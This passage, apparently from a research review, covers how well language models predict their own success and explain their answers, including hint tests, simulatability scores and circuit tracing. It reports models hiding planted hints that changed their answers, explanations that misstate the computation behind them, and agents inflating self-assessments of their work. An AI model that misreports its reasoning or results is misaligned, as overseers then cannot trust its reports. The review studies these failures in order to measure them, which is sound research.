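Developers can also train an agent to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in text-based simulations such as ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks by typing commands. With every action, the agent also stated the probability $c$ that it would eventually complete the task. It attempted each task six times, and each attempt ended in success ($Y = 1$) or failure ($Y = 0$). That outcome then determined the reward for every estimate made along the way:

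$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

This is one minus the Brier score of a single estimate. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability earns the highest average reward. If the true probability is $p$, the average reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

which is highest when $c = p$. For an agent with a 30% chance of success, saying 30% earns 0.79 on average and saying 0% earns 0.70.

A reward of $1 - |c - Y|$ isn't proper. If the true chance of success is 30%, saying 30% would earn 0.58 on average and saying 0% would earn 0.70. Training would push estimates below 50% down to 0% and estimates above 50% up to 100%. In one version, Hathidara added a small bonus for estimates near 50% to a strictly proper reward, to keep estimates from collapsing to 0% or 100%. With the bonus, the reward is no longer strictly proper, and when the true chance is 30%, the estimate that earns the most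 is about 36%.

In a preliminary test on recorded runs, the improper rule gave nearly the same AUROC as the Brier reward (0.84 versus 0.86). But an improper rule mainly damages calibration, which AUROC doesn't measure.

The training then strengthened whatever the agent had done in attempts that beat the average of their group of six:

$$A = (Y - \bar{Y}) + (r - \bar{r})$$

The bars stand for group averages. If all six attempts fail, the first bracket is zero, and the agent can only learn to state a lower confidence on that task.

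In ALFWorld, the four versions of the method reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agents learning that failure is common. Their average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always said 6% would also be well calibrated. But the agents did get better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, as AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

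Hathidara then separated two abilities that this AUROC combines. An agent may know which tasks it tends to fail, such as those where it has to heat something, or it may know that a particular attempt is going badly, for example because it has gone to the wrong room. When he compared different tasks, AUROC rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90 after training, though only one of the four increases was statistically significant. When he compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement. In a second simulation, TextWorld, the agent did get better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, but only in the first few steps.

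An agent that knows which tasks it tends to fail can better decide what to hand over to a person. This knowledge is less useful for deciding whether to abandon an attempt. It also doesn't require privileged access, since anyone with a record of the agent's past results could learn the same thing.

### Do more capable models know themselves better?

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved as models grew. For agents, the results are mixed. Barkan and colleagues found that stronger Claude models were less overconfident and better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would not, but they found no such trend in the Llama and GPT models. In a survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that small models are overconfident on most kinds of task, and larger ones mainly on difficult tasks.

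*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, with two small models on command-line tasks. Before starting, each model estimated its chance of success.

| Model | Easier benchmark: solved | Overestimate | Harder benchmark: solved | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
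| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

The strongest model was the least overconfident, but it may not have been better at predicting its own success. On the easier benchmark, the models' average predictions work out at about 86%, 77% and 80%, although their success rates differ by up to 31 points. A model that always predicts about 80% becomes better calibrated by solving more tasks. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

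*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) supports the same conclusion for behaviour such as flattering the user. Frontier models did not predict their own tendencies detectably better than small models did. The frontier models' predictions also matched the small models' behaviour about as well as their own. Frontier models seem to know more about how AI assistants behave in general.

Some newer models overestimate their success, while others usually underestimate it. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt programs without seeing the source code and then estimated their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was also overconfident, and on several runs it gave itself more than 90 points when it had scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10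 points. For example, it gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. But on one large program, it and Sol both guessed around 70% when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

### What poor self-prediction costs

The contract experiment shows that inflated estimates can lose money. They can also make it harder for a model to pick out its successful attempts, which Suvarna and colleagues tested. Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each task on the easier benchmark, and a model then picked the attempt it thought most likely to have succeeded. Picking at random would have solved 42% of the tasks, and perfect picking 85%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54% when it picked from its own attempts, while GLM-5.2 reached 65% with the same attempts. Qwen3.5-9B often solved a task but failed to recognise which attempt had succeeded. On one task, it rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one was.

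Better self-assessment can therefore raise performance when decisions depend on it. Li and colleagues got better results by restarting runs that ended with low confidence than by intervening mid-run. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides how to use its remaining computation. The agent did better on four benchmarks with three frontier models and judged its own work more reliably. But it also used more of its computing budget and built more on earlier results, so better self-assessment may explain only part of the gain.

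In Hathidara's ALFWorld experiment, on the other hand, the model became much better at predicting its success, but its success rate stayed at about 20%. This doesn't show that good estimates are useless, because nothing in the simulation depended on the stated confidence.

An agent sometimes doesn't need to predict its own performance, because it can check its progress as it works. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked recent models how long each of 222 tasks would take them. Most forecasts were too long, whereas people usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9. When the researchers instead told it to work for a set time, it was typically off by a factor of only 1.18, because it could check a clock as it went. Software tests can likewise let an agent check its code as it works, as Lean does for an agent that writes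 proofs.

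## Can an explanation be tested by whether it predicts behaviour?

An agent can run its code or check its proof, but nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer and compare it with the model's explanation. Researchers therefore use counterfactuals to check whether the answer changes when the explanation implies that it should. These tests show that models' explanations contain information about their behaviour, but give much weaker evidence that an explanation describes the computation behind an answer.

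### Planted hints

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the simplest test to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They added cues to the prompts for reasoning problems, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an expert. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models' chains of thought didn't mention the cues.

An experimenter can test an explanation by adding a hint that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a model chooses C on a multiple-choice question, but chooses B when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. The hint changed the answer, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added six kinds of hints to exam questions for two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1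 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning rewarded a model for using hints, it mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong option, and in 10,276 runs the model switched to it. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in these cases. It did in 69.7% of them, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Young also scored the same cases by searching for key phrases and sending only the unclear cases to three other judge models.

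| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is B | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists B as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found B | 79.4% | 88.4% |

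The phrase search counts any chain of thought that contains something like "the professor said", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 classified each one by whether its reasoning depended on the hint. As a result, the professor's opinion is the most acknowledged hint according to the phrase search and the second least according to Claude Sonnet 4. The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of them, almost twice Anthropic's figure.

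Users often see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, 28.6% of final answers mentioned the hint, compared with 87.5% of chains of thought. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0% and 93%. These counts don't establish Young's conclusion that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A keyword shows only that the chain of thought mentioned the hint, and a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

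Asking a model for its reasons afterwards doesn't help much. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) showed models online posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, along with the user's opinion. In cases where that opinion had changed the verdict of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, they asked it to explain its verdict. It never mentioned the user's opinion. On exam questions with planted hints, it mentioned the hint in 38% of the cases where the hint had mattered.

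### Why hint tests lose their signal

A hint test only works if the model changes its answers when given hints. If a model switches its answer on 200 of 500 questions, the experimenter has 200 explanations to examine, but a better model might switch on only four, and those questions are probably unusual. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company states that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

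Karvonen and colleagues wanted exam questions on which a hint reliably led Qwen3.5-397B to a wrong answer, but there were too few. When the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, the benchmark's answer key often seemed to be wrong. They had to plant hints for randomly chosen options instead, including correct ones.

Hints can still often change an accurate model's answers. In Young's experiment, Qwen3.5-27B answered 84.6% of questions correctly without hints, yet it switched to the hinted answer in 44.6% of runs on average, more often than any other model. But even a clear result applies only to planted hints. A model could acknowledge the professor's hint every time and still misreport how a patient's age affected its diagnosis.

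### Comparing mention with influence

Another weakness of hint tests is that a model can pass them by always saying the hint caused the answer. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 explain the other models' verdicts on the online posts. It attributed every verdict to the user's opinion, even when the verdict would have been the same without it. Opus would get a perfect score on a test that included only cases where the opinion changed the verdict.

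*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) raises the same problem for tests that insert a word into the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. A useful explanation has to mention what mattered and leave out what didn't. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a simple score, the phi-CCT (CCT stands for "correlational counterfactual test"). For each inserted word, the test records whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentions the word. Here are made-up results for 100 insertions.

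| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer stays the same | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The phi-CCT is the correlation between mention and influence:

$$\varphi = \frac{15 \times 65 - 5 \times 15}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 30 \times 70}} = \frac{900}{1833} \approx 0.49$$

The correlation is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. A hint test would use only the top row and report 15 out of 20, or 75%. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that the correlation uses all four cells, so a model gains nothing by mentioning every word or none. This also makes it a safer training target, which is how they use it.

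Siegel and colleagues give two examples in which Qwen2.5-72B judged whether one sentence follows from another. In the first, a teacher warns her students to be quiet in a museum, and the model was undecided whether she wants them to enjoy the trip. When "enjoy" was changed to "exultantly enjoy", the model called the second sentence a contradiction, and its explanation included the word "exultantly". In the other example, a man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the model was undecided whether the man is outdoors. When the building was described as "greyish", the model gave a 94% probability that he is. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, which had been just as true before the change. Few people would have guessed that the building's colour mattered, so only an experiment could show that the explanation was incomplete.

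The score depends on how often the inserted words matter, which is a drawback. In the table, the explanations mention 75% of the words that mattered and 19% of those that didn't. On one of the datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer. At that frequency, the same mention rates would give a phi-CCT of 0.17 instead of 0.49, because nearly all the mentioned words would be irrelevant. The score therefore favours brief explanations when influential words are rare. Siegel and colleagues propose a second measure that avoids this. They ask for explanations of different lengths, plot the two mention rates against each other, and take the area under the curve. For the single pair of rates above, the area is 0.78 however rare the influential words are.

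The researchers tested 75 models and found that larger models were more faithful within each family on this measure. But the tasks were common-sense ones, in which an accurate model gains nothing by hiding how it reached its answer. The researchers warn that such tests could overestimate faithfulness if models mainly conceal reasons that people would object to, such as a demographic bias. The scoring is also crude, because "The building is greyish, but that is irrelevant" would count as mentioning an influence.

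### Letting an observer predict

A better test would use everything in the explanation. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked whether an explanation lets people predict the model's answers to related questions, a property called simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says penguins can't fly, the explanation was misleading. The researchers found that people's predictions were often wrong, and that more plausible explanations did not make them more accurate.

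But an observer may predict well without any explanation. Many people would guess that a model which diagnoses heart disease in one patient will also diagnose it in a very similar one. Mayne and colleagues therefore have an observer make each prediction twice, with and without the explanation, and compute the normalized simulatability gain:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

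If the explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33, because they removed a third of the observer's errors. A rise from 0.94 to 0.96 gives the same gain, since it also removes a third of the errors. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means the observer did better without them.

A poor choice of related questions can make the test invalid. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea gives their weights as 2 grams and 1 gram. That isn't enough for an observer to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't include the weight the model would assign to a dollar bill. Artificial edits can also produce impossible cases. Mayne and colleagues show that an earlier method changed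 a real cancer patient's data to describe a woman in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later.

They avoided this by using real records. For each heart patient, they looked for other patients in the same dataset who differed in at most two features. They did the same with datasets on diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover and bank marketing, and added a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. This gave 7,000 pairs of questions. Eighteen models answered the questions and explained their answers, and five other models served as observers.

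### What 18 models' explanations were worth

Explanations helped observers predict the behaviour of all 18 models. The gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The last column of the table shows how often all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call this highly misleading unfaithfulness.

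| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
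| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Larger models did not always explain themselves better. The gain rose steadily with size among the six Qwen 3 models, but in the Gemma 3 family it stopped rising after the second-smallest model, and the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability. More reasoning before the answer made little difference. For the Qwen 3 models, the raw chain of thought helped observers less than the explanation written for the user, perhaps because it was about five times as long and the relevant parts were harder to find.

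The averages hide large differences between subjects. The gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where it was negative for some models, including Gemma 3 12B (−30.4%).

In one dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. But when the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal. An observer who believed either model's explanation would have wrongly predicted that the model would continue again, and would have had no reason for suspicion from the first answer alone.

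In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000, mainly because of her occupation. It gave the opposite answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both features changed at once, the pair doesn't show which one mattered. Across the income data, however, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, rather than hiding a bias.

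The last column of the table may overstate how often explanations misled observers. It counts every case where all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation, including cases where they would have been wrong without it. All five observers will also sometimes be wrong about a model that answers inconsistently, even if its explanation is honest.

### Do models explain themselves better than others do?

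An explanation might help predict a model's behaviour simply because it gives sensible reasons for the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
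| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than another model's explanations did, and the differences are statistically significant. But roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a different model. The observers apparently learned mostly what any capable model would say in support of that answer. Nisbett and Bellows found much the same in people, whose reports of what had influenced them mostly matched an outsider's guess.

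A case from the staff turnover data gives an example of the remaining tenth. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation was mainly that she had been there for less than two years, and Sonnet's was mainly that her pay was low for someone of her age and education. The next employee had a higher degree and had stayed for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, while Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five observers correctly predicted each model's second answer when they had that model's own explanation, and all five got it wrong when they had the other model's.

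Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged access, but it may have a simpler cause. A model that gives a lot of weight to length of service when it answers may also mention it whenever it writes about staff turnover, without using any information about its earlier computation. The comparison also favours self-explanation, because the replacement explanations came from models explaining their own answers, not trying to explain another model's. An outsider who had studied a few hundred of GPT-5.2's predictions might have noticed the emphasis on length of service and explained the predictions just as well.

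### The gain depends on the observer

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that explanations help both human and model observers predict a model's behaviour. The questions were yes-or-no puzzles, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Explanations raised a weaker observer's accuracy by about 31 percentage points but a stronger one's by only about 15, because the stronger observer could already predict many answers without them. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than chains of thought.

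Normalization only partly corrects for such differences. Among Mayne and colleagues' observers, Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 34%, while Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, a gain of 23%. The same explanations therefore scored lower with the better observer. A score of 34% is informative only when compared with scores from the same observers on the same questions.

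The observers also tended to predict changes that didn't happen, and explanations reduced this bias. When a model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% of the time with it. An explanation that makes the original answer sound firm could produce some of this improvement without giving the right reasons. That would also partly account for how well other models' explanations worked.

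How well explanations predict behaviour also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from yes-or-no answers to longer texts. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but were much less useful for predicting its medical suggestions. The researchers think the test suits tasks that depend on skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge. An explanation can describe the policy behind a summary, such as "I lead with the casualties", but it covers only a few of the many separate facts behind a medical suggestion.

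### Objections to changing the input

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations. They start from three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind such tests in 2020:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
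- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

They object to the first on the grounds that a language model can give different answers to the same input, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. This affects Young's hint test, which ran each question once with each hint and once without. Karvonen and colleagues reduced the problem by asking each question ten times with the hint and ten without, and counting the hint as influential only if it shifted the share of matching answers by at least 50 percentage points. Inconsistency also limits how well any observer could do in Mayne and colleagues' test. They estimated that an observer who always knew a model's most likely answer would reach a gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

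The first assumption has a deeper problem that repeated runs can't solve. Networks that always give the same answers may compute them differently, as Elton's Alzheimer's example suggests, and no test of their answers alone could tell them apart.

The second assumption fails because trivial changes, even a missing comma, can alter a model's answer. This problem most affects tests that insert a single word. Perhaps any adjective before "building" would have changed the answer about the sweeping man, in which case the colour was not the reason. Trying "brick building" and "old building" would test this. Hint tests need similar controls, such as an extra sentence without a hint. But if a comma does change the answer, an explanation that omits the comma is incomplete. Whether to call the explanation unfaithful depends on how complete one expects it to be. Most users would probably rather be told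 that trivial changes can alter the model's answers than read a list of every change that mattered.

The third assumption can fail because parts of an input often work together. Suppose the heart-disease model answers "no" if either blood pressure or cholesterol is normal. If a patient has both normal, raising only one leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that varies one factor at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters and penalise an explanation that correctly named both. The phi-CCT has this problem because it counts an unchanged answer as evidence that the inserted word was irrelevant. A hint test avoids it by scoring only the cases where the answer changed, which show that the hint mattered. Mayne and colleagues' test partly avoids it because some of their patients differ in two features at once.

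Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that altered inputs may be so unnatural that a model refuses to answer or responds to the strangeness. Siegel and colleagues kept only the 5% of insertions that sounded most natural, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The same risk arises when a language model writes the related questions, as in some of Hong and Roth's tests, but not with real patient records.

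These are good reasons to repeat runs, add control edits and vary several factors together, but they don't show that the tests are useless. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion, and their objections are weaker there. The observer faces the same questions with and without the explanation, so inconsistency and fragility make both predictions harder. Herrewijnen and colleagues would prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. But they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so judging explanations this way still requires a test of faithfulness.

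### Right predictions from a wrong account

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still misdescribe how the model works. Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which an AI investigator looks for odd behaviour in a model and runs experiments to explain it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program in which `randomNum(max, min)` multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. If `max` is 10 and `min` is 2, the result can be anything from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the inputs to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error once in 30 attempts.

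"The names misled it" is therefore a good explanation of Gemma's behaviour. It predicts that other names suggesting limits, such as `upper` and `lower`, will also cause errors, and they did in 57% of attempts. But it doesn't explain what happens inside the network. Gemma may recall a common function whose inputs have the same names, or it may compute the right range and then override it because of the names. Karvonen and colleagues state that they use "explanation" to mean a testable claim about behaviour, not an account of the model's internal computation.

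An explanation can also predict well while naming the wrong cause. Suppose the heart-disease model uses only cholesterol, but its explanation names age. In the hospital's records, older patients usually have higher cholesterol. If age and cholesterol lead to the same prediction for 90 of 100 comparison patients, an observer who believes the explanation will predict the model's answer correctly for those 90. Only the other ten, such as an old man with low cholesterol, would expose the mistake. Because the records describe real patients, they contain no impossible combinations of traits, but they also contain few of the unusual ones that separate one cause from another. Artificial edits can supply those unusual combinations, but they can also produce the unnatural inputs that Herrewijnen and colleagues warn about.

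A faithful explanation can also fail this test. In one dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but no observer could have used it to predict the next choice. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't give credit for such an explanation. To do so, they would have to ask the model the same question many times and check whether its choices were random. The method also gives no credit to an explanation when the observer would have predicted the answer without it.

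Researchers therefore interpret the same measurement differently. Mayne and colleagues treat the gain as a measure of faithfulness, while Hong and Roth treat it as a measure of usefulness, which explanations might have even if they are not strictly faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness, and argues that no single measure is enough for every purpose. On the evidence so far, Hong and Roth's interpretation is safer. A large gain shows that the explanation carries information about what the model will do on similar questions, but most of that information is available from other models too.

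Explanations that predict a model's behaviour in familiar situations may be enough for a doctor who wants to know how the heart-disease model will judge the next ordinary patient, but not for someone who suspects that a system behaves well only in those situations. The system's explanations could predict its behaviour in all of them and fail in the first situation where its real reasons would produce different behaviour from its stated ones. Mayne and colleagues leave open how their results would apply to models with an incentive to misreport their reasons.

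## Do models have access to their own computation?

Researchers can sometimes trace part of a model's computation, which behavioural tests can't show, and compare it with the model's explanation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for a simple sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

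The researchers found that the network added 36 and 59 using two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other found only the last digit, using a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining "near 92" with "ends in 5" gives 95. The traced computation contains no carrying step, unlike the method children learn.

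Claude's explanation is partly right, because the network did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The explanation is unfaithful where it describes carrying the 1 and adding the tens separately. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arises because the model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted the network until its sums came out right, but the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying the 1.

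### How the tracing works

The tracing method comes from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. They found single neurons hard to interpret because one neuron often seems to have several unrelated functions, so they train a replacement model that imitates parts of the original network using easier-to-interpret units called features. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it. For a particular prompt, they calculate how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer, drop the weak connections, and group similar features by hand. The resulting diagram of the main steps is called an attribution graph.

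The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test its findings on the original model. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

The researchers tested the addition features in a similar way. The "6 plus 9" features are also active when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When they replaced these features with the ones for "9 plus 9", Claude's prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the features supply the last digit.

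Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of the mechanism. The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly. It also copies, without explaining, the attention patterns that determine which earlier tokens the original draws on. The graph is therefore good evidence that Claude uses the two routes, but weaker evidence that it uses nothing else, because a carrying step could exist in the part the method doesn't capture.

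In another example, Claude's explanation matched the graph much better. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude answered "visual disturbances" and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active before Claude answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

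Claude's explanation was therefore faithful about the main step. But a doctor who had read the same description could have given the same explanation without knowing anything about Claude. To show that a model has access to its own computation, researchers need a test on which the model would do better than an outsider.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own answers, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model to make the same predictions, using records of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, though only on fairly simple tasks.

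In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept this as privileged access but note, as Binder's team did, that the model could succeed by simulating itself. It could begin to work out its answer internally and use that to predict the property. The prediction could be right even if the model had no information about why it gives that answer. Self-simulation could also contribute to the small advantage that models' own explanations have over those from other models.

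Siyuan Song and colleagues looked for privileged access in two other areas and did not find it. In one study, models' answers to grammar questions predicted their own word probabilities no better than they predicted those of very similar models. The other study tested models' reports of their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly judge whether its temperature was high or low. But Aoki and colleagues recount that Song's team found the judgment followed the style of the sentence. A model asked to write a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and one asked to write a "factual" sentence reported a low one. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well. The temperature reports therefore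 don't count as introspection under Song and colleagues' strict definition, because another model can do equally well without more computation.

The result of such a comparison depends on what the outsider can see. Suppose a model helps people choose flats, and reports that it gives price twice as much weight as size. Someone who has seen only this conversation can't check that, but someone who has watched the model make thousands of choices can estimate the weights from them. Singh and colleagues make this point about an experiment in which researchers planted such preferences in a model. The model has privileged access to these preferences compared with the first observer, but not compared with the second.

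### Solving the task from the input alone

Li Ji-An and colleagues tried to test directly whether models have access to their activations. They had Llama models read short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and sorted the descriptions into two groups according to the models' activations. After seeing examples with their group labels, a model could often assign the right label to new descriptions.

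But the labels may match something in the text. If one group contains mostly kind actions and the other mostly cruel ones, a model can succeed by recognising kindness. Singh and colleagues therefore created labels that still depended on the activations but no longer matched the meaning of the descriptions. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label. For another set of labels from the original study, they trained a simple classifier only on the numbers that represent each word before the network processes the text, and it did at least as well as the models.

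Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, a model read a false claim, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and predicted whether "Paris" had a low, medium or high presence in its own computation. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. A classifier that received only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma. Singh and colleagues suspect the classifier used simple facts such as how common each word is.

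These results show that the models didn't need access to their activations for these tasks, not that they lacked it. Aoki and colleagues designed a task that a model couldn't solve from the text alone. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times, and after each repetition it received a score to maximise. The score came from a probe that used the model's activations to measure, for example, how positive or negative the sentence was, but the model wasn't told this. If it could control its activations, they should have become more positive when the score rewarded positivity and more negative when it rewarded negativity. In a typical case, they became more positive under both kinds of score and under random scores. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and datasets.

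### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used another way to keep the answer out of the text, called concept injection. To inject "bread", Lindsey first recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a list of numbers, $v$, that represents bread. While the model answered an unrelated question, Lindsey added a multiple of $v$ to its activations at one layer:

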